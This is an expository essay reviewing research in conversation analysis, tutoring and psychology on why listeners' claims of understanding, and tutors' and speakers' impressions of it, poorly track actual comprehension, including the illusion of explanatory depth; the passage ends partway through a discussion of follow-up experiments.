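# Why listeners' claims of understanding are weak evidence of comprehension

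## What does "yes, I understand" tell a speaker?

A claim of understanding is a response, such as "yes", "right" or a nod, by which listeners indicate that they have understood without showing what they understood. People make these claims in lessons, doctors' surgeries and police interviews, and in front of computer screens, and whoever is explaining usually takes them as a cue to go on. Psychologists, sociologists and education researchers have asked how much these claims reveal about what the listener understood.

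Suppose a statistics tutor explains that averages from small samples vary more than averages from large ones. The tutor draws two rows of dots, talks for a minute and asks, "Do you understand?" The student says, "Yeah," and the tutor turns the page.

From this, the tutor learns that the student was listening, recognised that she was expected to answer, and is willing to move on. But the tutor does not know how the student understood the idea. The student may think that small samples give lower averages, or she may have followed the dots and missed their point. "Yeah" fits either case as well as it fits full comprehension. "Do you understand?" is a comprehension-gauging question, which listeners answer by reporting whether they follow, so the tutor has only the student's own report.

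To check a listener's claim to understand, one has to decide what someone who understands can do. Someone who understands that small samples give extreme results more often than large ones can explain the point in her own words. She can predict that a school with 40 pupils is more likely than one with 2,000 to come at the very top or bottom of a league table. She can also apply the idea to a poll of thirty voters in a close election, and notice the error when a newspaper credits the small school's teaching for one excellent year.

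A student may have one of these abilities without another, paraphrasing the rule well but still admiring the tiny school. In *Claims and demonstrations of understanding in whole class interactions*, a study of 39 mathematics lessons in English secondary schools, Ingram and Andrews describe a boy in a revision class who had justified the size of an angle by pointing out that the triangle was isosceles. When the teacher asked what he understood by the word, he correctly mentioned two equal angles but wrongly called the two sides perpendicular. He could use the term in an argument but couldn't define it correctly, and asking "do you understand isosceles?" would probably have revealed neither fact.

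Mondada (2011), in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction*, traces the link between understanding and ability to two philosophers. Ludwig Wittgenstein connected understanding with knowing how to go on, and Gilbert Ryle distinguished verbs of process, like "play", from verbs of achievement, like "win". "Understand" is a verb of achievement, so a listener can sincerely claim to understand and be wrong, just as a player can sincerely claim to have won and be wrong about the score.

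### Claiming and demonstrating

Most later work relies on the distinction Harvey Sacks (1935–1975) drew between claiming understanding and demonstrating it. Heritage recounts in *Conversation Analysis* that Sacks began lecturing on conversation at UCLA in 1964, and that the lectures helped to found conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk turn by turn. Mondada retells an example Sacks invented, in which one person asks where another is staying and is told "Pacific Palisades", a district of Los Angeles. The reply "oh Pacific Palisades" only claims recognition, since anyone who heard the name could repeat it. The reply "oh at the west side of town" demonstrates recognition, because it contains something the other person had not supplied.

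Mondada adds a third possible reply, "oh in the center of town". This reply is useful because it contains a mistake that the other person can see and correct, whereas a bare repetition gives them nothing to correct.

A response demonstrates understanding to the extent that someone who hadn't understood would find it hard to produce. In one lesson that Ingram and Andrews transcribed, a teacher asked what makes a histogram a histogram, and a student answered, "because the bars can be wider". This is correct, and better evidence than a "yes", but a student could have memorised it. An explanation of why the width matters (the area of a bar, not its height, represents the count) would be harder to fake.

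In the same lessons, teachers treated the two kinds of response differently. After "does that make sense?" and a chorus of "yeah", one teacher said "okay" and moved to another student. After a demonstration, teachers stayed with the content. One asked why it makes sense to average quarterly ice-cream sales over four points, heard "because there's four quarters", and pressed the student until he added that he meant four in a year. In just over 40% of their checks on understanding, teachers did not wait for an answer, and whenever none came they carried on as if the class had said yes. Ingram and Andrews make no claim about what the students understood, so these findings don't measure comprehension. They do suggest that many of these questions were hardly working as questions, since teachers did not use the "yeah" to decide what to do next.

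### Grounding and repair

Speakers rely on much the same evidence in ordinary conversation as teachers do, so careless teaching doesn't explain this. Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that by uttering a sentence, a speaker only presents it. The listener still has to accept it by giving evidence of having understood, and the speaker has to accept that evidence in turn. They called this joint work grounding. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks how much time off Norman gets. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again and replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday". If he had named a sum of money instead, he would have revealed a misunderstanding, and the two would have had to sort it out before going on.

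Clark and Schaefer sorted the positive evidence that a listener can give into five types and graded them, roughly, from weakest to strongest. Put in terms of the statistics lesson, they are:

1. Continued attention: the student keeps looking at the dots and shows no puzzlement.
2. A relevant next contribution: the student goes on to whatever naturally follows, such as answering a question or starting the exercise.
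3. Acknowledgement: the student nods or says "uh huh" or "yeah".
4. Demonstration: the student shows what she took the tutor to mean, for instance with a paraphrase.
5. Display: the student repeats some or all of the tutor's words verbatim.

The top of this scale conflicts with Sacks, who counted repeating "Pacific Palisades" as a mere claim of understanding. The conflict mostly disappears when we consider what the speaker needs to establish. The exact digits of a telephone number are the whole message, so hearing them repeated is enough to confirm that the listener understood. But a perfect recitation of an idea about sampling shows only that the listener caught the words. The second type is also hard to place on the scale. A listener who answers "about a hundred miles" when asked how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry reveals much more about how she took the question than any "uh huh"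 could. A student who picks up a pencil and starts the exercise reveals very little until the tutor sees the work. For a tutor, then, the content of the response matters more than its place on the scale.

How much evidence of understanding a speaker needs depends on the purpose of the conversation. On this account, speaker and listener aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991) developed the point in *Grounding in Communication*. People swapping gossip can let a lot go unchecked, whereas callers to British directory enquiries read the number back more than 70% of the time. Speakers also can't require strong evidence every time, because each confirmation would then need its own confirmation. People escape this regress by accepting weaker evidence at each step, until one of them carries on with the conversation.

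Two people can also hold different standards for understanding without noticing. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son to work a machine. The son thinks he understands, while the father still has serious doubts and keeps testing him. The statistics student may be in the son's position. When she says "yeah," she may understand well enough to move on to the next point but not well enough to use the idea in an exam, which is the standard the tutor cares about.

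*Repair* (Albert and de Ruiter, 2018) defines repair as the process by which people detect and resolve problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. Speakers often repair their own talk in mid-sentence. When the listener raises the problem, as with "pardon" or "huh?", the repair is other-initiated. Speakers can also make a repair after the listener's response reveals a misunderstanding. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, someone asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. "No," says the questioner, "I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The questioner could catch the error only because the reply had content. If the listener had made a similar error while following a long explanation and had only murmured "yeah", the response would not have revealed it.

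On this view, a listener who says "uh huh" or "yeah" is declining a chance to ask for repair. Sacks went further. In *Subject Index*, a guide to his published lectures, Jefferson summarises him as holding that a listener's "yeah" shows awareness that a place for comment has come up, and that nobody should read it as "I understand what you said". That remark concerns the "yeah" people say while someone else is talking. A "yeah" in answer to "Do you understand?" does claim understanding, but it is the same word and takes as little effort to say.

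Albert and de Ruiter hold that people treat the absence of visible misunderstanding as good enough to proceed. Clark and Brennan disagree, arguing that people also look for positive evidence of understanding, because otherwise they would accept a good deal with little justification. The classrooms where silence passed for a yes seem closer to Albert and de Ruiter's account. The dispute makes little difference for the tutor, since a "yeah" is enough on either account.

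### What makes evidence weak

The likelihood ratio makes "weak" exact. It is the probability of a response from someone who understands, divided by the probability of the same response from someone who does not. One uses it through Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form, the rule is that the odds that a listener understands, after the response, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With U for "the listener understands":

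$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{not } U \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid U)}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } U)}$$

A response is weak evidence when its ratio is close to 1, because a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 students who understand the point about samples say yes when asked, and so do 80 of every 100 who don't. The ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, so a tutor who started at even odds should be about 54% confident that a student who says yes understands. Suppose the tutor asks about the two schools instead, and 70 of every 100 students who understand give the right answer with a sound reason, compared with 10 of every 100 who don't. The ratio is then 7, and such an answer should raise the tutor's confidence from 50% to about 88%.

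In this example, students who understand are more likely to say yes than to pass the test, but a yes is weak evidence because students who don't understand also say it readily. The conversation doesn't show how often either group says yes. Finding out requires a separate measure of what listeners know, which tutoring researchers have collected. It also requires deciding what U stands for, because a yes may be fair evidence that someone caught the gist but poor evidence that they could spot a misuse of the idea.

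### Two routes to a false yes

Some listeners who say yes do not know that they have misunderstood. The person who named the surveyor sincerely gave a helpful answer, but to a question nobody had asked. Clark and Schaefer allow for this throughout by writing that a listener who accepts an utterance gives evidence that he "believes he understands". Even a sincere yes is therefore no more reliable than that belief.

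Other listeners know that they are lost and do not say so. In one of Ingram and Andrews's lessons, a student said "I don't understand" just as the teacher finished setting a task. The teacher promised to come over and started the seven minutes allotted for the work. Such admissions were rare in whole-class talk, but that alone does not show whether students were rarely confused, rarely aware of it or rarely willing to say so. Jefferson's index records an observation by Sacks that hints at unwillingness. "What?" can mean "I didn't hear" or "I didn't understand", and Sacks noted a preference for "I didn't hear". (In conversation analysis, a preference is a bias in how people organise talk, not a private wish.) The reason is presumably that missing a word does not reflect on anyone's intelligence.

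Both kinds of listener say yes without understanding, so a count of false yeses will not show how many there are of each. The proportion affects what a tutor should do. A gentler manner, or a private way to admit confusion, may draw out the student who knows she is lost, but it will not help the one who sincerely believes she follows. The question about the two schools can catch both, and for the second student a wrong answer may be the first sign of a problem. Many listeners are presumably somewhere in between, vaguely aware that they missed something and hoping the next example will clear it up.

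## How well do students' answers and tutors' impressions track what students know?

Tutors repeatedly ask students whether they understand, and the students later take exams, so researchers can compare students' answers with what they know. In *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994) made this comparison for 27 undergraduates in a research methods course at Memphis State University.

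All 27 students attended as a course requirement, so the group was not limited to struggling students. The tutors were three psychology graduate students who had done well in the subject but had never tutored anyone in it. Each student attended two sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, each on a topic students usually found difficult, such as hypothesis testing or factorial designs. Before each session, the students had heard a lecture on the topic and had textbook pages to read. Audio problems ruined ten of the 54 sessions, which left 44 transcripts.

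Person and colleagues measured how often each student answered yes or no to comprehension-gauging questions. They also graded the students' answers to the tutors' other questions. If a tutor asked what a t-test was, "Ya know, two samples and all" counted as vague, and "It tells you if there is an interaction" counted as wrong. A complete answer had to explain that the test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two groups' means differ. The researchers compared these measures with the students' scores on 150 multiple-choice exam questions and with their final course grades, which also included lab reports and homework.

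Questions that gauge comprehension, such as "Do you understand?", made up 35% of the tutors' questions. Students answered yes to 57% of them and no to 7%, and didn't answer the other 36%, so about nine in ten answers were yes. The same students did less well on questions about the material. They gave complete answers to 40% of these, partial answers to 33%, and vague, wrong or no answers to the rest. Timing explains some of this difference, because tutors usually asked "Do you understand?" after explaining a topic, but could ask a question like "What is a t-test?" before. Still, students gave vague, wrong or no answers to questions about the material about four times as often as they said they didn't understand.

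The correlations with achievement, on a scale from −1 to 1, are below. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| How often the student gave | Exam score | Course grade |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to a comprehension-gauging question | .07 | .05 |
| No to a comprehension-gauging question | .42* | .20 |
| A complete answer to a content question | .32 | .43* |
| A vague, missing or wrong answer to a content question | −.52* | −.49* |

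How often students said yes when asked whether they understood was almost unrelated to how well they did in the course. Students who more often said they didn't understand got higher exam scores, which is the opposite of what most tutors would expect. Person and colleagues concluded that answers to comprehension-gauging questions are misleading, and that tutors should be suspicious of students who rarely say they are lost.

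They also concluded that tutors should rely on students' answers to content questions. Complete answers alone support this rather weakly, since they predicted exam scores less well (.32) than saying no did (.42). The share of bad answers predicted achievement better than either. This is likely because 60% of the tutors' questions needed only a word or a short phrase. Correct answers were therefore often easy to give, so a wrong answer to one of these easy questions was a clear sign that the student was having trouble.

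Students' own questions would not have helped the tutors much. Students asked about 21 questions a session, and those who asked more tended to get slightly lower grades, though this result was not statistically significant. Questions about how or why something happens correlated with higher exam scores (.44), but only 22% of students' questions were of this kind, or four or five a session.

Person and colleagues also tested for a curve in how often students with different exam grades said yes to comprehension-gauging questions. Middling students said yes most often and the best students least often. The rate was 46% for A students, 62% for B students, 61% for C students, and 52% for those with a C− or D. This curve is at most a hint. The researchers called it only marginally significant and asked for more work on it, and even "marginally significant" may overstate the evidence. The test result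 they printed, F(2,30) = 2.16, gives a probability of about .13, not below .10 as they reported. It also implies more data points than there were students, so some students were presumably counted twice.

### Why better students said no more often

One explanation is that better students are better at noticing when they are lost. Person and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Chi, Bassok and three colleagues, who recorded what college students said to themselves while working on physics problems. The good students said more often than the poor students that they didn't understand. *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations* (Chi and Bassok, 1988) describes the research behind this finding. Students explained worked mechanics examples to themselves, and the "good" ones were those who later had more success with the end-of-chapter problems. These students monitored their own comprehension more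 accurately and usually tried to explain the gaps they noticed. The sample was only eight students, according to *Chi et al.*, Andy Matuschak's published reading notes on the 1989 paper.

An example from Chi and Bassok suggests why a weak student might not notice a gap in her understanding. Asked for the mass of a block on a slope, a weak student remembered that force equals mass times acceleration and tried to find the mass by rearranging the equation. But the force in that equation is the net result of several forces, such as gravity and the pull of a string, which the student has to identify herself. Chi and Bassok suggest that weaker students picture mostly the things the problem mentions, such as the block, the slope and the angle. Someone with that picture has no reason to feel that anything is missing. If a tutor had asked this student whether she followed the equation, she could sincerely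 have said yes.

Person and colleagues relate their result to Miyake and Norman's (1979) claim that learners must master a certain amount of material before they can accurately judge what they know. This would explain why A students said yes less often than B and C students. It doesn't explain why the weakest students also said yes less often, since they should have been the worst judges. Person and colleagues suggest that the material overwhelmed these students so much that they could hardly fail to notice they were lost. The pattern may not be real, and Person and colleagues use two separate explanations to account for it.

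Good students may also say no more often for reasons other than better self-monitoring. They may find it less embarrassing to say they're lost, because one admission won't change what the tutor thinks of them. Person and colleagues mention politeness as a reason for false yeses. Good students may also have a stricter standard for what counts as understanding, like the father in Clark and Brennan's example who kept testing his son on the machine. Or tutors may have taken them further into the difficult parts of a topic, where there was more to be confused about. Person and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations. If good students say no more often because they notice more of their confusion, then teaching weak students to admit confusion won't do much, because they are aware of less of it.

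### From students to single answers

The argument is weakest where it draws conclusions about individual answers from Person and colleagues' comparison of students across a whole course. They did not check whether a student who claimed to understand main effects actually did.

How often students say they understand can be unrelated to how much they know, even when their answers are informative about individual topics. In an invented example, a tutor asks a strong student and a weak student "Do you understand?" about the same ten topics. The strong student understands eight topics and says yes to seven of them, and no to everything else. The weak student understands four topics and says yes to all four, but also to three of the six he doesn't understand. Both say yes seven times, so the tutor can't tell from their yes rates who is stronger. Yet all seven of the strong student's yeses are correct,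 as are four of the weak student's seven. Yes rates could therefore have a near-zero correlation with exam scores whether a yes is fairly informative about the topic in question or worthless.

The exams further weaken the comparison, because only 10% of their questions covered material from the tutoring sessions. A student could have understood everything her tutor explained and still done badly on the other 90%.

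The sample was also small. With 27 students, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with exam scores runs from about .05 to .69 for saying no and from about −.32 to .44 for saying yes. The intervals overlap considerably, and saying yes could have a moderate positive correlation with exam scores that the study was too small to detect. Students also rarely said no, so a student's rate of saying no could depend on one or two occasions. Finally, Person and colleagues reported twenty correlations. If none were real, about one would be expected to reach significance by chance. More than that did, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain the surprising result about saying no.

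The study is good evidence that students very often say they understand, and that a tutor can't tell strong students from weak ones by counting how often they say so. It is also plausible that a student's yes about a particular topic is a poor guide to whether they understand that topic, but testing this would require asking students whether they understand an idea and then asking them a question about the same idea.

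Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment of Tutees' Understanding?*, collected figures that come close to this, though for another purpose. University biology students tutored 22 German seventh-graders on blood circulation. The children then took a 25-question multiple-choice test on common misconceptions, with instructions to tick "don't know" when uncertain. On average they got 49% right and 43% wrong, which leaves about 8% for "don't know". So when children lacked the right answer, they chose a wrong one about five times in six, even though they could have ticked "don't know".

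Some of the children's wrong answers were probably guesses, since schoolchildren are used to guessing, and choosing an option on a test isn't the same as claiming to understand. But the children had just spent a long session on this material, and they admitted ignorance about as rarely as the Memphis students did. They were answering a test rather than their tutor, so they probably weren't trying to spare the tutor's feelings.

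### Can tutors tell without asking?

A tutor who doesn't trust a student's "yes, I understand" might still hope to judge from the whole conversation. She has heard the student's hesitations and half-sentences, and may feel that she knows how much the student understands.

Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, tested whether tutors know what their students understand. Eleven undergraduates in biology or nursing each tutored two eighth-graders on the circulatory system. Twice during each session, the researchers had the student draw and explain the path that blood takes through the body, while the tutor drew and explained what she believed the student thought. Equipment failures left usable data from 15 of the 22 pairs.

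Tutors identified a student's model correctly 82% of the time when it was the most accurate of the seven that students commonly form, but only 15% of the time when it was any of the others. The difference arose because tutors assumed the most accurate model in 77% of cases. A tutor who assumes that nearly every student has understood will be right about nearly all those who have, so the 82% is little evidence of skill at diagnosis.

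Tutors were better at noticing gaps in students' knowledge than false beliefs. They knew about 63% of the correct ideas that a student was missing, but only 7% of the incorrect ideas that students revealed in their drawings and explanations. This is a problem for teaching because an explanation that would fill a gap may not correct a false belief, since the student may interpret it to fit what she already thinks.

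Each tutor taught her first student however she liked, but could only prompt the second to explain more, without supplying any content. When tutors taught freely, they assumed every time that the student held the best model, and they detected none of the incorrect ideas. When they were limited to prompts, they assumed this 65% of the time and detected 13% of the incorrect ideas. It makes sense that tutors learn more about students who do more of the talking. But the comparison is between five pairs and ten, and the prompted session always came second, when the tutor had had some practice.

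Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) concluded that tutors judged students from the perspective of their own correct understanding. Tutors could tell roughly how much of the correct account a student knew, but they were poor at reconstructing a student's mistaken account. Herppich and colleagues used the same method with 22 tutor-student pairs and found similar results. Tutors believed that 82% of the children had a correct model of the circulatory system, but only 36% did.

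After a long session with one child, the tutors in that study also predicted how that child would answer each of the 25 test questions. Their predictions matched the child's answer 43% of the time. The children answered 49% of the questions correctly, so the tutors would have done slightly better by always predicting the correct answer, which requires no knowledge of the child.

The tutors did not follow that rule literally. They expected the children to be right on 58% of questions and wrong on 26%, which leaves about 16% for "don't know", twice the share the children chose. As in Jeong and colleagues' study, tutors found it easier to imagine that a student knew nothing about a point than that he believed something false about it.

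Herppich and colleagues found that more accurate tutors had students with better models of the circulation (a correlation of .59), and took this as a sign that accurate assessment helps students learn. It seems at least as likely that tutors tend to assume students understand, and so look accurate when they happen to have a student who does. Tutors who knew more biology also judged their students better (.47 and .48 on the two measures). Part of the reason may be that it is hard to predict a child's correct answer without knowing the correct answer, and the tutors averaged only 64% on a test of their own knowledge.

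The tutors' inexperience might explain such results, so in *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (2011), Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues went on to compare 25 university students with 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average. They scored each child's model of the circulation from 0 to 11, with 10 and 11 counting as correct, and scored the tutors' guesses the same way. By the end of the session, the children averaged 7.93, while the tutors' guesses averaged 10.07. The teachers overestimated by 1.95 points and the university students by 2.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

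Experience did help in other ways. Between the middle and the end of the session, the university students' overestimates grew from 1.04 points to 2.28, while the teachers' stayed about the same. The teachers' ratings of their own accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy (at about .5), but the university students' ratings were unrelated to theirs. The university students also rated their accuracy higher than the teachers did. So an experienced teacher's sense that she has misjudged a pupil is some evidence that she has. Both groups were more confident in their judgments at the end than in the middle, but on average they were no more accurate.

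Together, these studies are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. All of them used the circulation of the blood, with children of about 12 to 14, and the two German papers may have studied largely the same university students. Tutors may find it easier to judge students in a subject such as algebra, where students write down each step. Still, the errors in all of these studies were large and went in the same direction.

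Tutors also don't always act on signs of confusion. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) describes a close analysis of one physics student working with an experienced tutor. On one problem the student showed confusion six times, and the tutor ignored it five times. He was following his own plan to teach the student to draw the forces on a diagram and add them up, which had nothing to do with what was confusing the student. This is only one problem with one student, but it resembles the lessons in which Ingram and Andrews saw teachers carry on after getting no answer. A tutor who ignores confusion and then asks "Do you understand?" is relying entirely on the student, who is poorly placed to diagnose the problem.

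AI tutors must also judge what students know, and they may also overestimate it. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested whether language models can imitate how novices reason and judge their own progress. They compared the models with 630 remarks that real students made while thinking aloud over chemistry problems, and with logs of the students' attempts and requests for hints. The simulated students were too coherent, too wordy and too confident. A model that represents students this way could be expected to overestimate real ones, as the human tutors did, though Borchers and colleagues tested imitation rather than diagnosis. The paper, published in February 2026, predates the current generation of models.

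### Do speakers know when they have got through?

Tutors who overestimate their students might be projecting their own expertise onto them. But people also overestimate how well they have been understood when their only advantage over the listener is knowing what they meant.

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, gave 40 pairs of people ambiguous sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man may have had the gun. In each pair, a speaker who knew the intended meaning read the sentence aloud, and a listener chose a meaning. The speaker then guessed whether the listener had chosen correctly. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, speakers turned away after each sentence so that they couldn't take hints from the listener's face.

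Speakers believed they had been understood 72% of the time, and listeners had in fact understood 61% of the time. The 11-point gap is modest, but speakers still thought they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood. They wrongly thought they had been misunderstood in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood. (The Maroon and a university news story, Schonwald's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both give 46% as the share of "they understood me" judgments that were wrong, but the other percentages put that share at about a quarter.) So the speakers' impressions had some value, but speakers failed to notice nearly half of the misunderstandings.

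The speakers knew in advance that every sentence was ambiguous. They overestimated how clearly they had conveyed their meaning more on sentences like the one about Angela, where a well-placed pause might help, than on sentences where a single word had two meanings. They therefore seem to have trusted their tone of voice to make their meaning clear.

In a second experiment, 37 people who knew the intended meanings heard recordings of the speakers and guessed what the listeners had understood. They estimated that listeners understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. Knowing the intended meaning therefore can't alone explain why the speakers were so optimistic. Keysar and Henly attribute the optimism to the act of speaking, which takes up attention and makes people very aware of the emphasis they have just put on a word. If that is right, someone who sits in on a lesson may judge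 the student's understanding better than the tutor can.

Listeners in the experiment couldn't ask who had the gun, and speakers couldn't rephrase, so they lacked most of what people normally use to establish that they have been understood. But Keysar argued that ordinary speakers probably do worse, because nobody warns them that what they are about to say is ambiguous. The size of the error in normal conversation is therefore uncertain, but it persists even where people can talk freely and have good reason to be careful. The University of Chicago's *All research* page describes a study of hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not identify the piece of information that the departing intern thought most important, yet the interns rated the quality of the handovers as high.

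Keysar and Henly also asked the listeners how confident they were. Listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood a sentence as when they had understood it, so a speaker who asked "Did you get that?" would have learned very little from an honest answer. This item-by-item comparison is missing from the Memphis tutoring sessions, but it covers short ambiguous sentences rather than explanations.

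Lau and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with Chinese speakers and listeners, and the linguistics blog Language Log quotes the results in *Illusions of understanding*. The listeners thought they had identified the right meaning 85% of the time, which was 41 percentage points too high. The speakers thought they had been understood 70% of the time, which was 26 points too high. The researchers then played recordings of the speakers to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese and asked them to choose from English versions of the meanings. The Americans also overestimated how much they had understood.

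## Why do people sincerely believe they understand when they do not?

The listeners in Keysar and Henly's experiment, who were as sure when wrong as when right, had no reason to pretend. People evidently judge their own understanding by something other than the understanding itself. To find out what, psychologists have asked people to rate how well they understand everyday objects and then try to explain them. They have also asked readers to rate how well they followed a text and then tested them on it.

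### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to rate one's understanding of how something works higher before trying to explain it than after. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, and Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the procedure, which most later studies have shortened or adapted:

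1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (expert understanding) by studying examples of what shallow, partial and deep knowledge of a device look like.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, showing how each step causes the next, and then rated those items again.
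4. They answered a question about each of the four that required knowing the mechanism, and gave another rating. In their own version, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber.
5. They read a short expert explanation and, in the light of it, rated how well they had understood the item beforehand.
6. They rated how well they understood the item now.

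The last rating is a useful check. It went up, so participants weren't simply giving a lower number every time someone asked.

The first studies were small, with 16 graduate students, then 33 undergraduates at Yale and 24 at a less selective university. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimated drop of 0.49 standard deviations in the second and third studies. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating after explaining would be lower than about 69% of the ratings before it. This is a clear but moderate effect. Many people who had just failed to explain a zipper still thought, presumably correctly, that they had some idea of how it worked.

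Rozenblit and Keil also tested people's knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots), and procedures (such as cooking pasta). The drop was much smaller for facts and stories, and it disappeared for procedures. General overconfidence would have produced a similar drop for every kind of knowledge, so something about explanations must make them especially easy to overrate.

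One of several causes Rozenblit and Keil suggested is that people looking at an object such as a bicycle can work out a good deal from its visible parts, and may mistake this for knowledge they already had. Consistent with this, participants rated their understanding higher for devices with many visible parts and few hidden ones. But people can see an object every day without learning how its parts are arranged. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) describes a study in which most people, including many experts, could not accurately draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

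People may also confuse one level of explanation with another. Someone who knows that pulling the tab joins two rows of teeth knows what a zipper does, but may not notice that he doesn't know what holds the teeth together. An explanation has no obvious end, either. A person trying to name the capital of Peru can tell whether he has come up with a name, but a person thinking about how a zipper works can stop at the tab, the slider or the shape of the teeth and feel finished at any of them. And because people seldom explain zippers to anyone, they have few failed attempts to remember.

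Education doesn't protect people from the illusion and may even extend it. Gaviria and Corredor describe work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as WiFi. This is possibly because graduates remember once understanding these topics and don't notice how much they have forgotten. A tutor should therefore be careful when a student says she understands because she "did this last year".

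### Do people answer an easier question?

In ordinary English, a person can "understand how a speaker works" just by being able to use it. Zemla and Corral point out that when someone holding a phone and a new wireless speaker asks, "How does this work?", she wants to know which button to press, and an account of short-range radio waves would not help her. Similarly, someone who rates her understanding of how a zipper works at 6 out of 7 may be correctly reporting that she can use one.

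Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 undergraduates, two of whose devices, a zipper and a hand-operated air pump, they later had to explain. Some rated their understanding of each device in general, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had. Others rated how well they understood its physical and mechanical workings. The more specific question shrank the drop by 0.52 standard deviations for the zipper and 0.73 for the pump, and for the pump it eliminated the drop. (Their combined analysis treats two answers from the same student as if they came from different people, so it looks more certain than it is. But the effect also shows up for each device on its own.)

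The researchers also suspected that people know more than they manage to write down. To draw this knowledge out, they had some students list objects similar to the zipper or pump and compare them with it before explaining how it works. The explanations stayed shallow, and for the zipper, students' ratings of their own understanding dropped more than they had without the comparison. One failed attempt doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, but it counts against the view that people who can't explain a device understand it and merely lack the words.

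Zemla and Corral lowered people's ratings of their own understanding without asking them to explain anything. They showed 329 undergraduates pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood how each one works. Half saw whole devices, while the others saw the same kinds of devices with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its bonnet open. On a 7-point scale, the average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. The average was lower for the exposed version of every device except a spray bottle, where the ratings hardly differed.

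A dismantled stapler looks unfamiliar and untidy, which could lower people's ratings of their understanding without making them think about mechanisms. Zemla and Corral's second experiment avoided this problem by using no pictures. Participants answered true-or-false questions about either mechanisms or functions and were not told whether they were right. Those asked about mechanisms gave lower ratings. The students in the two groups presumably had similar knowledge of staplers, so the difference came from what they were thinking about when they rated themselves.

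Rozenblit and Keil's finding that visible parts go with higher ratings may not conflict with these results, because devices that show most of their parts also tend to have fewer parts and may be easier to understand. Zemla and Corral avoided this problem by comparing ratings of the same devices.

If people are answering an easier question, they may not be under any illusion. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz think that much of the effect comes from ambiguous instructions. Zemla and Corral reply that the usual procedure begins with a detailed example of a mechanistic explanation, so participants have been told which kind of understanding to rate and are mistaken about themselves if they think of the other kind. Rozenblit and Keil also found the effect for earthquakes and tides, which have no function, so people are unlikely to be confusing function with mechanism. The drop in ratings may have been a little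 smaller there than for devices.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) provide a further test in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, though they did not design it as a direct comparison. Their first experiment asked people how well they understood six devices. Their second told people to consider whether they could state "precisely how each step causes the next step". The average first rating was about half a point lower with the stricter instructions (3.47, against 3.99), as one would expect if people answer vague questions more generously. But after people tried to explain a device, their ratings of it fell by about as much in the second experiment as in the first (0.36 points, against 0.39). A vague question seems to account for part of the overestimate, but some of it remains when the question is precise.

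Whether we call this an illusion or an ambiguity matters little to a tutor. "Do you understand?" doesn't specify a level of understanding either, so the statistics student may be truthfully saying that she followed the two rows of dots.

### Does explaining reveal gaps or just lower confidence?

The usual account of the illusion is that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers. If that were the whole explanation, the attempt should not change how well they think they understand snow or speedometers. Meyers and colleagues tested this by having people rate their understanding of six things, explain one, and then rate all six again.

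The participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first two experiments, they rated a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. The third kept the zipper and the speedometer, and added snow, earthquakes, the effect of legal immigration on American jobs and the effect of trade with China on American citizens. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group explained nothing. They spent the time between ratings typing out a description of a bedroom. The average drops, in points on the 7-point scale, were:

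| Experiment | The item people explained | The other five items | All six items, for people who copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who had tried to explain one thing lost confidence in their understanding of the others as well. How similar the things were made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, participants rated the similarity of each pair of devices, such as a sewing machine and a zipper or a zipper and a helicopter, and these ratings did not predict how much confidence dropped.

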